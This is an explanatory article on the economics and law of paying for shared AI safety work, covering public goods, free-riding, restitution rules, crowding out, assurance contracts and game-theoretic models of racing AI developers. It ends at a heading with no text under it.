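# Paying for shared AI safety work: voluntary funding, free-riding and reimbursement

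## What shared safety work is and who is supposed to pay for it

Shared safety work is research, testing, repair or cleanup that lowers risk for parties other than the one paying for it. In AI, it covers published research on how to make a model do what its makers intend (alignment research), tests that any laboratory can run to check for dangerous abilities, patches to software that thousands of companies depend on, and restoring computer systems that someone else's AI has damaged.

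Economists study why a party would spend money on something that mostly helps others, and how much it will spend, while lawyers study when that party can recover the money from someone else. A reimbursement rule is any rule from case law, statute or contract that determines whether a payer recovers money from others, and how much. These rules connect the two fields because a company may make different spending decisions if it expects its money back.

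### Public goods, spillovers and free-riding

Economists call something a public good when one party's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep non-payers from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses these two properties to sort goods into the usual four types. An oil reserve is a private good, because a burned barrel is gone and the owner can refuse to sell. Academic journals are club goods, because an extra reader leaves no less for the others but the publisher can lock people out. Ocean fish are a common good, because any boat can catch them and they can run out. A stable climate meets both conditions for a public good.

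Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that people use to compare AI models, come close to that last type. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the definition to them. Once a benchmark has become a public standard, researchers, regulators, corporate buyers and the public all use the results, but its builder captures only part of the value. The cost also recurs, because old tests become too easy as models improve and someone has to write harder ones.

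A spillover is a benefit of one party's spending that reaches others who did not pay for it. The term is broader than "public good", since a spillover may reach only a few known parties. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider whose language model serves several competing companies, such as travel agencies that each run a customer chatbot. If the provider trains the language model further so that it stops giving bad legal advice about cancellations, every agency gains, whereas extra training that one agency does on its own data benefits only that agency. The provider recovers some of the benefit through the access fee it negotiates with each agency, but Tsoy finds that it may still spend too little, since the fees do not return the full surplus. Tsoy's analysis does not cover catastrophic risks. Fees probably help least with those, because many of the people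 the work would protect are not customers of anyone involved.

Free-riding means benefiting from work that others pay for while contributing less than one's share. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of the AI industry's reputation. Customers can judge an industry more easily than a single product, so a developer that takes few precautions gains from the trust that more careful competitors have earned. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, concedes that there is no direct evidence for rare and severe accidents, because AI had not had one when he wrote, so he argues from nuclear power.

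A company can free-ride without acting in bad faith. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a company may sincerely intend to put safety first and still face shareholders who want corners cut. Shared safety work would also require some developers to slow down, narrow a release or pay for standby capacity, while its benefits spread thinly over everyone. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) traces both free-riding and holdouts to that mismatch. The economic argument for expecting too little funding is, in short, that each party counts only its own share of the benefit.

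### Who has the duty

None of this settles who ought to pay. For that it helps to sort the work by duty, which gives three cases.

No law or contract requires anyone to do some kinds of shared safety work, including most alignment research and most shared tests. A developer could usually stop publishing its alignment research without breaching any law or contract.

Other safety work is another party's duty, as when a company has to fix its own defective product or clean up after its own system, but somebody else does it first. The obligor is the party that the law or a contract requires to do the work or bear its cost. For example, according to DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, recital 13 of the directive provides that a developer of software, including AI systems, should count as a manufacturer, and so may have to pay when a defective product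 does damage. But a duty to compensate injured people is not a duty to repay a stranger who fixed the flaw before anyone got hurt, and much of the legal difficulty comes from that difference.

The remaining case is a joint duty, where several parties owe the same work or the same compensation. Suppose a retailer's chatbot destroys a customer's files, and both the firm that built the chatbot and the developer of the underlying model are liable. Under joint and several liability, the customer may collect the whole loss from either of them. According to the European Parliament's summary, the same directive entitles the one that paid to seek compensation from the other in accordance with national law. The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own law.

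Restitution is the branch of law that makes a party give back, or pay for, a benefit it would be unjust to keep for free. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011) sets out US law on the subject and has a chapter on "unrequested intervention", or help that nobody asked for. Restitution matters most where the work was another party's duty. For example, a company that cleans up a mess its competitor had to clean up has saved the competitor money and wants to be reimbursed.

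The main obstacle to reimbursement is usually the rule about volunteers. In law, a volunteer is a party that does or pays for something without a duty, a request or another recognised reason. According to CALI's *Restitution & Volunteers*, which is written for law students, the starting point is that a volunteer has no right to restitution. This legal meaning differs from the everyday one. A developer that acts out of public spirit and funds research it has no duty to fund is a volunteer, but a company whose engineers spend a night repairing a rival's dangerous flaw for entirely selfish reasons may be one too, depending on which reasons the courts recognise.

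Contribution and recourse arise from joint duties. Contribution is a claim by a liable party that paid more than its share against others liable for the same harm. Recourse is the right of a company that has compensated a victim to pass all or part of the cost to another responsible company. The two overlap, and the European Commission's 2022 proposal for the directive mentions them together, leaving unchanged the national rules on "contribution or recourse" between jointly and severally liable companies (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*). How much the payer gets back can therefore differ between member states.

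| Case | AI example | Who has the duty | How a payer might recover money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unowed work | Alignment research, common tests | Nobody | Agreement in advance; without one, usually nothing, because the payer is a volunteer |
| Another party's duty | Patching another company's product, cleaning up after its system | The obligor | Restitution, unless the payer counts as a volunteer |
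| Joint duty | Compensating someone whom a chatbot harmed, where its builder and the model's developer are both liable | Several parties | Contribution or recourse |

The same work can move between these rows, because a test that a developer runs voluntarily one year may be legally required the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. It adds that most such practices remain voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

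### How much of AI safety is a public good

Quite a lot of safety is part of making a good product. A chatbot that invents company policies loses customers' money, and such unreliability probably slows the adoption of AI for core work in finance, so a developer that fixes it wins business. Trout argues more generally that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, and that competition will lead developers to fund a fair amount of safety where accidents are frequent and hurt customers. He does not extend this argument to catastrophes. Preventing a rare and uncertain disaster gives a developer no clear edge over rivals, and the payoff comes too late for a startup that has to raise its revenue this year.

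Trout cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70% wanted society to prioritise safety research "more" or "much more". When the question included more examples of routine failures, such as biased decisions, that total held steady but fewer people chose "much more", which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. His argument from competitive advantage is stronger than this evidence. The survey is thin support because it recorded opinions, which shifted with the wording of the question, and did not measure spending.

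Research divides in a similar way. For years, developers have paid to refine reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, because it makes their products usable. Exploratory work, such as attempts to build systems with formally verified safety guarantees, has large upfront costs and produces results that others can copy. Trout suspects that such work is undersupplied, which fits a general finding he cites that spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other assets.

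Owners can withhold some safety work. Blomquist and colleagues note that the inputs (computing power, research money and skilled people) are scarce and excludable, since an engineer who spends the week on one company's problem cannot spend it on another's. The resulting knowledge looks far more like a public good, though trade secrets and patents can keep others from using it for a time. During that time, an unpublished method for catching a misbehaving model is a club good available only to its owner.

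Developers and governments often have a motive not to share safety work, because some safety methods also make models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the safety-capability paradox. They regard monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms as fairly easy to separate from capability, unlike alignment research, reliability improvements and techniques for supervising very capable systems. Developers also have a selfish reason to pay for safety work that improves capability.

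What remains is protection that nobody can be excluded from, above all a lower chance of a disaster that crosses borders. How money helps depends on how contributions combine, and Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three patterns. In an aggregate effort, such as writing common standards for safety assessment, the result grows with the total contributed. For a weakest-link good, the least careful party sets the level of protection for everyone, as when unsafe development in one place endangers people everywhere. A single best shot is a breakthrough, perhaps in formal verification, that one group can make and everyone can then use. A rich developer could pay for a best shot alone, but no amount of spending on its own models will raise the level set by a less careful developer.

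### The case for the framing and the warning that comes with it

The idea that safe AI is a global public good is at least ten years old. AI Impacts (2016) applied it to a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligent AI, but acknowledged that industry was leading at the time. Industry still leads, so the question now concerns companies as much as states.

Blomquist and colleagues use the framing to explain why markets may underprovide safety, because the developer bears the costs privately and cannot capture all of the benefit. They see this as support for public investment and international coordination, and they point to working precedents in climate policy and public health. They also allow that a "privileged group" might supply the good because its members have enough at stake to do so whether or not others join in. For example, a great power might set and enforce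 safety standards for its own reasons and protect other countries as a side effect, although rivalry between such powers could undo part of the gain.

The sixteen authors mainly warn that a language of collective responsibility could weaken accountability, because people now tend to treat AI safety as the responsibility of leading developers and leading states. They also worry that if everyone expects companies to share their safety advances while bearing the development costs, companies may invest less, and the framing would then worsen the free-riding it describes. The authors do not all endorse every point, and they offer a research agenda rather than a policy.

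The warning is easier to apply once duties are clear. When a developer repairs its own dangerous product, the whole world benefits, and in that sense the repair resembles a public good, but the developer is still responsible for doing it and paying for it. The problem arises when someone classifies such work as research that nobody has a duty to do and asks others to fund it. The accountability worry has much less force for research that really is nobody's duty, because funding it doesn't relieve anyone of a duty.

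### Harms that developers do not pay for

Bengio and colleagues explain underinvestment in safety differently. Their account of market failures starts with harm to outsiders. When an AI system helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Developers have even less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition adds to the problem, since a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one.

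The law might correct this by making developers pay, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can. Outsiders struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full details of how they manage risk. Responsibility is also shared among model developers, application builders, the companies that deploy the result, and users. Their report makes no policy recommendations.

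Externalised harm and the public-good problem are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. When harm is externalised, a developer does not pay for damage that its own system does, and the natural response is to identify the party or parties who owe that duty and enforce it. With a public good, a developer does useful work for others without being paid for it. Liability does little to fix that, and the options are subsidies, joint funding or some form of reimbursement.

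In the abstract of a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, Amanda Askell raised an objection to both stories. If competition makes companies skimp on safety, it should do so more often in other markets than it does. Her answer is that customers, liability law and regulation normally hold companies to a decent standard, and the problem appears where these are too weak, for instance because buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Whether competition leads to underinvestment in AI safety therefore depends on how weak these pressures are in AI, which is a matter of evidence.

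### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory works out what self-interested parties would do under stated assumptions. It can show that underfunding follows from those assumptions and in which direction a new rule would work, but not how large the effect is in a real industry. Its results also depend on assumptions such as Tsoy's that accidents cost only the companies using the AI model, not its provider, though Tsoy finds similar results in an extension that relaxes this assumption.

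Court decisions are good evidence of who had to pay whom in a particular dispute and why, but they provide little evidence about parties who never sued or whether companies later changed their spending. Laboratory experiments are better for establishing cause and effect, because researchers can change a single rule, such as a refund, and see how contributions change. However, the sums are usually small, and the players are individuals who don't have to consider a board or competitors. Field studies of other industries involve real money and real hazards, but laws, prices and public alarm tend to change at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. Lessons from a chemical spill also may not apply to a software flaw.

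Of these, only company records provide direct evidence about AI developers. They are selective, however, because developers keep much of what they know about their products proprietary, as Bengio and colleagues note. Evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term is also limited. An announcement can establish that a company promised a sum, but not what it would have spent anyway or whether its rivals spent less as a result.

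## Economic theory of voluntary contributions

How much a company would voluntarily spend on shared safety work depends on how much the work is worth to that company. Suppose three firms benefit from one pool of safety work, such as a common set of tests, and each decides alone how much to pay into it. If they pay in a total of G million dollars, the pool is worth 60 ln G million dollars to the large firm, 30 ln G million to the middle firm and 10 ln G million to the small firm. Because ln is the natural logarithm, every doubling of the pool is worth the same amount to a given firm, about $42 million to the large one and $7 million to the small one. "Large" and "small" refer only to how much a firm values the pool, so a company with modest revenue could be the large firm.

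### Three firms and one pool

When the pool holds $G million, another $1 million is worth $60/G million to the large firm, which is the slope of its value curve. The firm keeps paying until this value falls to the $1 million cost, at G = 60. By the same calculation, the middle firm would stop at G = 30 and the small firm at G = 10 if each were the only contributor.

Each firm can use what the others pay for. Once total spending, G, reaches $60 million, another million is worth $500,000 to the middle firm and about $167,000 to the small one, so neither pays anything. No other split of the $60 million is stable. If the middle firm paid $10 million and the large firm $50 million, the middle firm could save money by cutting its payment, and the large firm would then want to fill the gap. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no firm can do better by changing its own choice alone,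 is for the large firm to pay $60 million and the others nothing.

The efficient level is higher because all three firms use every million. Spending should continue until the last million is worth $1 million to the three of them together, so 60/G + 30/G + 10/G = 1, and G = 100. The rule that the sum of everyone's marginal values should equal the marginal cost is called Samuelson's condition, after Paul Samuelson, who set it out in 1954. Raising spending from $60 million to $100 million would cost $40 million and bring the firms $51.1 million of extra value, so they forgo a net gain of $11.1 million.

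The efficient level of 100 counts only the benefits to the firms. If everyone else in the world together valued the pool at 400 ln G, the efficient level would be 500, and the firms would still spend 60.

| Firm | Would spend alone | Spends alongside the others | Value gained if G rises from 60 to 100 | Net change if it also paid a share in proportion to its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (60 ln G) | 60 | 60 | 30.6 | +30.6 |
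| Middle (30 ln G) | 30 | 0 | 15.3 | −14.7 |
| Small (10 ln G) | 10 | 0 | 5.1 | −4.9 |

(All amounts in $ million. The proportional shares are 60, 30 and 10.)

The last column shows why the firms may not agree on the efficient level. The middle and small firms already get a pool of 60 for free, so a deal to pay in proportion to value, though it sounds fair, would leave them worse off.

### Olson and the exploitation of the large

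The large firm gets 60% of the value and pays all of the cost. This fits the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that, in small groups, the member that values a public good most tends to carry a disproportionate share of the burden (Shimizu 2015, *Economics of Alliances*). This is usually called the exploitation of the large by the small, although the small members exploit the large one only by declining to pay.

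Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the idea to NATO, since forces that deter an attack protect every member. In their simple version, a country's willingness to pay for more defence doesn't fall as it spends more, and the larger country pays for everything, as the large firm does above. When they allowed for the strain of spending, which lowers that willingness, the smaller country usually paid something, but still less than its share of the benefit.

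Olson and Zeckhauser then checked whether richer members spent a larger percentage of their income on defence. Across the 14 members the rank correlation was 0.49, with the United States spending 9.0% of national product and Luxembourg 1.7%. This is modest support from a small sample, and the United States had reasons to arm that had little to do with its allies. Portugal, one of the poorest members, spent 7.7%, which they attributed to a purely national goal, suppressing an independence movement in Angola.

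Olson and Zeckhauser thought small members usually have the advantage in bargaining over contributions. A large member could threaten to stop paying until the others joined in, but it would lose the most if it carried out the threat. It also has less to gain, because a small member's contribution would add little.

Such a threat benefits the large member if others believe it. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian studied what happens when one party moves first. In the three-firm example, suppose the large firm publicly and irrevocably committed to paying nothing. The middle firm would then pay $30 million, the pool would shrink by half, and the large firm would come out $18.4 million ahead, because it would save $60 million and lose about $41.6 million in value. The order of moves can therefore make underfunding worse, and Varian advises having the party with the least to gain relative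 to its costs go first. Whether such a threat would work among AI companies depends on whether a company can bind itself this way when everyone knows it would want to step in later.

Varian points out that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work, even if another party could do it more cheaply. Suppose the small firm's engineers can build for 50 cents what costs the others a dollar. The small firm would still stop at 20, well short of what the large firm wants, and the large firm would go on building 60 at full price. It would be efficient for the small firm to do all the work and build 200, for the same $100 million as before. No firm has a reason to arrange that unless money can move between them, for example through a rule that makes the others refund part of the cost.

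### When outside money replaces private money

If a foundation gives $20 million to the pool, the large firm, which wants a total of only $60 million, cuts its own payment from $60 million to $40 million, so the total doesn't change. This is crowding out, and here it is one for one. The total rises only if the foundation gives more than $60 million. To reach the efficient level of $100 million, the foundation must pay the whole amount, which raises the total by only $40 million.

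Peter Warr (1983) and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, give the general results on moving money between parties that already contribute. Suppose a tax change takes $5 million from one company that pays into a pool and gives it to another that also pays in. The second company pays in exactly $5 million more and the first exactly $5 million less, so the pool and each company's money for other things stay the same. The result fails for larger shifts, because a company that has stopped contributing cannot cut its contribution further. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, note that if a government taxes the givers a fixed sum and spends it on the same good, their giving falls by the full amount, because they treat the tax as a contribution they have already made.

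One-for-one crowding out needs several assumptions, and Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, go through where it fails:

- Each contributor cares about the size of the pool and not about who filled it.
- Each takes the others' payments as given when it decides.
- The money comes from the contributors, and nobody loses as much as it was already giving.
- The prices of other goods don't change.

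An outsider's money breaks the third assumption, since a foundation does not tax the firms it helps. Whether it still displaces private money one for one depends on income effects, meaning whether a firm wants to spend more on safety as it gets richer. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* give a formula for the share of outside money that a single contributor offsets, (s·v″ + w″)/(v″ + w″). Here s is the share of that money the contributor paid in tax, v″ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar kept for other uses falls as the contributor keeps more, and w″ measures the same for the pool. The offset is complete if s = 1 or v″ = 0. The three firms have v″ = 0, because each dollar they keep is worth the same to them however much they have spent.

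A firm with $120 million that wants to spend equally on safety and everything else will spend $60 million on each. If a foundation adds $20 million to safety, the firm cuts its own safety spending to $50 million, so the total rises to $70 million, an increase of only half the gift. If a government instead taxes the firm $20 million and spends the money on safety, the firm cuts its own safety spending to $40 million and the total stays at $60 million.

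A rich developer that can raise capital for any work it considers worthwhile probably resembles the three firms, so a grant for work it already funds would mostly save it money. A start-up short of cash is more like the firm with $120 million. If no company was already funding a piece of work, every outside dollar adds to the total spent on it. This is a reason for foundations to prefer the exploratory research that companies neglect.

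Switching to a related cause may not avoid the problem. Suppose one company funds tests, another funds patches, and a third funds both. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Itaya in which, if income moves from the first company to the second, the third shifts its own money from patches to tests, and total funding for each stays the same.

The assumption that prices stay fixed is doubtful in AI, because safety researchers are scarce and a large grant could push up their pay. Barbieri and Malueg found that when each party's valuation of the public good is private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

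### Totals, weakest links and best shots

The theory so far assumes that the level of a public good depends on the sum of contributions. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that it often doesn't, and the three patterns described earlier (aggregate effort, weakest link and best shot) come from his work. Free-riding takes a different form in each.

A shared library of test questions is close to an aggregate-effort good, because each added question catches a few more failures no matter which company wrote it. The three-firm result therefore applies directly, with one firm paying and the rest free-riding.

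In a weakest-link case, suppose each of the three firms offers a model that could help someone design a pathogen. A person who wants that help will use the model with the poorest safeguards, so everyone gets only the lowest of the three levels of protection. Suppose also that each unit of safeguards costs a firm $1 million and that the firms value the lowest level as they valued the pool. The small firm won't go beyond 10 units, and the others gain nothing by exceeding it, so all three stop at 10. Nobody is free-riding in the ordinary sense, because a firm that cuts back also reduces its own protection. But the efficient level is 33.3 units each, and stopping at 10 costs the firms $50.4 million in total, compared with $11.1 million when contributions add up.

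Harrison and Hirshleifer write in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* that in theory free-riding should be least for weakest links. They are right about free-riding, but the loss can still be large when the firms differ. If all three valued safety equally, they could reach the efficient level without help. They could also get stuck below it, because a firm that expects the others to stop at 5 has no reason to go past 5. Varian takes the highest stable level as the likely one, which seems optimistic for rivals that keep their safeguards secret.

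In this case, money helps most when it goes to the firm that values safety least. If all three firms raised their safeguards from 10 to 11, the large firm would gain $5.7 million before costs, so it could pay the small firm's extra million as well as its own and still profit. Newcomers also do more damage in this case. A fourth developer that valued safety at only 5 ln G would add nothing to the library of test questions, but it would lower the common level of safeguards from 10 to 5.

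A reliable method for detecting hidden goals in a model would be a best-shot good, since one laboratory could find it and publish it for everyone. Partial efforts are useless because half a method detects nothing. Varian treats this case as equivalent to the adding-up case, in which the party that values the good most does all the work, but the example has a second equilibrium. If the middle firm is already committed to a method that costs 30, the large firm can't get one that costs 60 by paying the difference. It would have to pay for a complete method of its own, and it does better to accept the cheaper one. The work may therefore fall to a firm that wants less of it, which fits Harrison and Hirshleifer's statement that free-riding should be greatest for best shots. The example assumes that money reliably buys the method. If research may fail, it is worth paying for several attempts at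 once, so some apparent duplication is useful.

How the companies' efforts combine also affects how well liability works. If a failure harms two companies and the law makes one compensate the other in full, the compensated company has no reason to take care. Varian finds that this does no harm in the adding-up case if the company that pays is the one that can prevent failures most cheaply, because that company should be doing all the work anyway. In the weakest-link case both companies have to take care, so he concludes that the law needs to set a standard of due care and require payment only from a company that fell below it.

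### Why companies might give more

The three firms care only about the pool and their money. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that this assumption fits charity badly. It implies that the fraction of people who give shrinks to zero as the population grows, which is plainly false. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, lists three facts that the standard theory gets wrong: many people contribute, they contribute a lot, and government money does not displace private money dollar for dollar. The first is less of a problem when the theory is applied to AI, because a handful of developers do most of the frontier work, but companies may well have motives beyond the pool and their money.

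One motive is the private benefit that comes with the public one. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that countries spend more on forces that also serve national ends, and concluded that allies that distrust each other may keep larger forces than allies that get along. In the three-firm example, suppose the middle firm learns enough from its safety work to get back 60 cents of every dollar in better products. Its real cost is 40 cents per dollar, so it pays until 30/G = 0.4, at G = 75, and the large firm now pays nothing. With this motive, contributions should depend more on how commercially useful the work is to each firm than on the firm's size.

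Warm glow is the satisfaction of giving, apart from what the gift achieves. James Andreoni added it to the model in 1989 and 1990 to explain charitable giving. Because someone else's gift doesn't provide this satisfaction, outside funding no longer crowds out a donor's own giving one for one. Suppose the large firm also values its own payment g at 10 ln g, so that it pays 70 at first. When a foundation adds 20, the firm cuts its payment to about 54, and the total rises to nearly 74. The firm's cut still offsets about four-fifths of the foundation's money. A company doesn't feel warm glow, but its founders and researchers can, and a company that must compete for idealistic staff may act as if it did.

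A company that gives for the sake of its reputation would probably favor work that outsiders can see and credit to it, so it would endow a prize before it paid to maintain an obscure piece of code. Reputation can also reverse crowding out. If buyers compare companies, a company that has announced nothing is worse off once a rival announces a contribution. The motive is weaker where buyers judge the industry as a whole, as Trout argued.

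Firms may also contribute voluntarily to head off regulation, but this need not increase total funding. Suppose a law would make the three firms fund the pool at $100 million in proportion to value. According to the last column of the table, the large firm would welcome the law, while the middle firm would lose $14.7 million and the small firm $4.9 million. The two free-riding firms therefore have a reason to prevent it. If a voluntary payment of $10 million from the middle firm would persuade legislators to drop the bill, the payment would be worth making. But the large firm would then cut its own payment by $10 million, so the pool would stay at $60 million and the public would get no additional safety. Real regulation also brings paperwork and restrictions that a large developer may dislike, in which case it would join the effort to prevent the law. Either way, such contributions should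 grow while a bill looks likely to pass and fade once it no longer does.

### Assurance contracts

A party may also decline to contribute because it fears its money will be wasted. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguishes this fear from free-riding with the example of a town that must build a six-foot dike before a flood. A five-foot dike is useless, so even a resident who would never free-ride on his neighbours won't dig if he expects them to stay at home.

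An assurance contract addresses the fear of paying into a project that others don't fund. Pledges become binding only if they reach a set threshold, and otherwise everyone keeps their money. Free-riding is still possible if the threshold can be met without one of the parties. If every party's pledge is essential, nobody can free-ride, and everyone pledging is an equilibrium. Nobody pledging is also an equilibrium, because a person who expects the contract to fail has no reason to pledge.

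The three firms could use such a contract, provided that the shares reflect what each would have without it. If the large firm pledges 82, the middle firm 14 and the small firm 4, and all three must sign, the large firm gains $8.6 million over the old equilibrium and the others gain a little over $1 million each. The large firm still pays 82% of the cost because the other two can rely on it to pay 60 alone if there is no contract.

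Tabarrok adds a bonus for people who pledge to a contract that fails. In his example, from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a public good is worth $100 to each of ten people and costs $800. An entrepreneur offers to produce it if all ten pay $80. If fewer than ten pledge, those who did get their money back plus $5. Anyone who expects another person to refuse should pledge, because that earns $5. Anyone who expects the other nine to pledge should also pledge, because that brings a net gain of $20 instead of nothing. Pledging is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. If everyone sees this, the entrepreneur pays no bonuses, but if one person refuses, the entrepreneur owes the other nine $45 in total.

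All this assumes that the entrepreneur knows what the good is worth to each party. If values are instead private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, Tabarrok finds that a profit-seeking entrepreneur facing a large group sets terms under which the contract succeeds only half the time, even when the good costs nothing to make. The bonus also has to be about as large as the price. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* similarly argues that the contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

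AI developers are at least few and known by name, but they have reason to hide how much a shared test is worth to them. The contract also needs a definite deliverable, such as a set of tests for a particular danger. A promise to make progress on alignment wouldn't work, because nobody could tell whether the entrepreneur had kept it.

### Limits of the theory

The values in the example are invented, and nobody can work out the real ones from a company's accounts. Suppose the middle and small firms each valued the pool at 59 ln G instead of 30 ln G and 10 ln G. They would still pay nothing and the large firm would still pay 60, but the efficient level would be 178. An observer who saw only the spending could not tell the two situations apart, so nobody can calculate the size of the underfunding from theory alone.

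Adding motives such as warm glow, reputation and private benefit makes the theory fit better but also makes it harder to refute. The right mixture of motives can reproduce almost any pattern of giving, so the theory is testable only if researchers measure the motives separately. For instance, paid participants in laboratory games give more than the model without these motives predicts, but that alone doesn't show why.

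These models also assume that firms choose once, know their own interests and have no obligations to others. Real developers deal with each other year after year, and often don't know what a safety method is worth until they have tried it. Because the models leave out obligations, they would also treat a company's repair of its own defective product as a voluntary contribution to the other firms.

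## Models of competing AI developers

Unlike the three firms in the pool example, AI developers compete with one another, so money or time that one of them spends on safety may let a rival pull ahead. The safety tax is what a developer gives up in speed, performance or money to make a system safer. When this tax is large, a developer has a reason to skimp even on safety work whose benefits it would keep.

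Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled how the value of being first can weaken developers' incentive to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses the same problem without a formal model. Jensen and colleagues (2023) studied how the price of computing power and subsidies for safety affect competing developers. Several models from 2026 extend this work. They differ mainly in what the developers compete for and who, if anyone, pays for safety.

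### A provider and its customers

In Tsoy's model of a language model provider and the competing firms that it serves, the provider moves first and decides how much safety training data to collect, n. Each firm then bargains with the provider over an access fee, collects k units of its own data, and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how expensive the remaining errors are, and β sets how quickly they fall as data accumulates. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units of the provider's data do as much for each firm as 10 units of its own, but the provider's data reaches every firm at once.

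Each firm stops collecting data when another unit would save it less than it costs. Suppose that happens at a total of 10 units. If the provider's data is worth 4 units to the firm, the firm adds 6, and if it is worth 7, the firm adds 3. The provider's data again crowds out the firm's own one for one. The provider's extra data saves the firms money but makes no product safer until it is worth more than 10 units by itself.

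The provider and each firm negotiate a fee that splits their combined gain from a deal according to bargaining power. The provider has already paid for its data by then, so that cost doesn't affect the fee. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription, the provider gets half of what each firm gains. If better data would save ten firms $1 million each, the provider collects $5 million, so it won't spend $6 million on data that is worth $10 million to its customers.

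With equal bargaining power and ρ at 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider chooses an n only a quarter as large as the industry would want, as long as the firms are still collecting data too. Charging by use widens this shortfall, because a fee on each token (the unit of text in which providers measure use) raises a firm's cost of output and leaves less gain to split.

The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider for more data, but each bargains alone. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider and recover part of the subsidy by taxing the companies involved. This would work like a reimbursement rule, since the beneficiaries would repay some of the cost. In Tsoy's results, however, subsidising the provider makes products safer only once the firms have stopped collecting data themselves. Until then, a subsidy has to go to the firms to raise safety.

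Competition among the firms has the opposite effect. A safer product takes customers from rivals, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Only the provider therefore underfunds safety in this model. The cost formula describes errors that become rarer in a predictable way as data accumulates, so the results have little bearing on disasters.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

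Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study disasters. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. While the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the rate never falls as the gap widens. Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

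exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i is its own capability and A_j its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

Suppose the danger above the threshold is a constant rate, λ. Two firms that both move at the speed of the threshold avoid the danger but give up growth worth (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing together is better for both once λ is at least that large. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

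If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the two figures are 0.5 and 1. The firms race when the danger is below 0.5, racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is above 1, and both racing and pacing are equilibria in between. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the danger is equivalent to a constant 0.9. Two firms level with the threshold get 0.40 times their initial rate of profit by pacing together and 0.345 times by racing. A firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down against a rival that will race regardless, and 0.3448 if it races too. This small difference is enough to keep self-interested firms racing, even though both would prefer to pace together.

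Faster safety progress, greater danger, more patient firms and openness about unreleased models all favour pacing. If rivals can see a new model only when a firm deploys it, the firm can race in secret during the delay and gain a lasting lead before they react. When the danger is intermediate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it. Such evaluators might be worth paying for even if they never found a flaw, because they would make it safer for each firm to slow down.

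Faster safety progress does not always end the race, however. If the danger grows in proportion to a firm's distance above the threshold, a faster-rising threshold leaves less to gain from racing but also keeps racing firms closer to safety. With α at 2, β at 1 and a discount rate of 3, the danger has to rise by about 7.45 per unit of distance to rule out racing when g is 0.5, and by just under 4.8 when g is 0.9. As g approaches 1, the requirement levels off at 4. A leader already far above the threshold prefers to keep racing because it would have to wait so long for safety to catch up, which is a reason to fund safety research early.

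Nobody in this model pays for that research. The threshold rises at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, so they can neither contribute to safety nor free-ride on it. If a donor made the threshold rise faster, pacing would hold under a wider range of conditions, but the model can't show whether companies would cut their own safety budgets in response. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know where the threshold lies and how dangerous it is to cross, though real developers don't know either of these things.

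### Whether a bigger catastrophe slows the race

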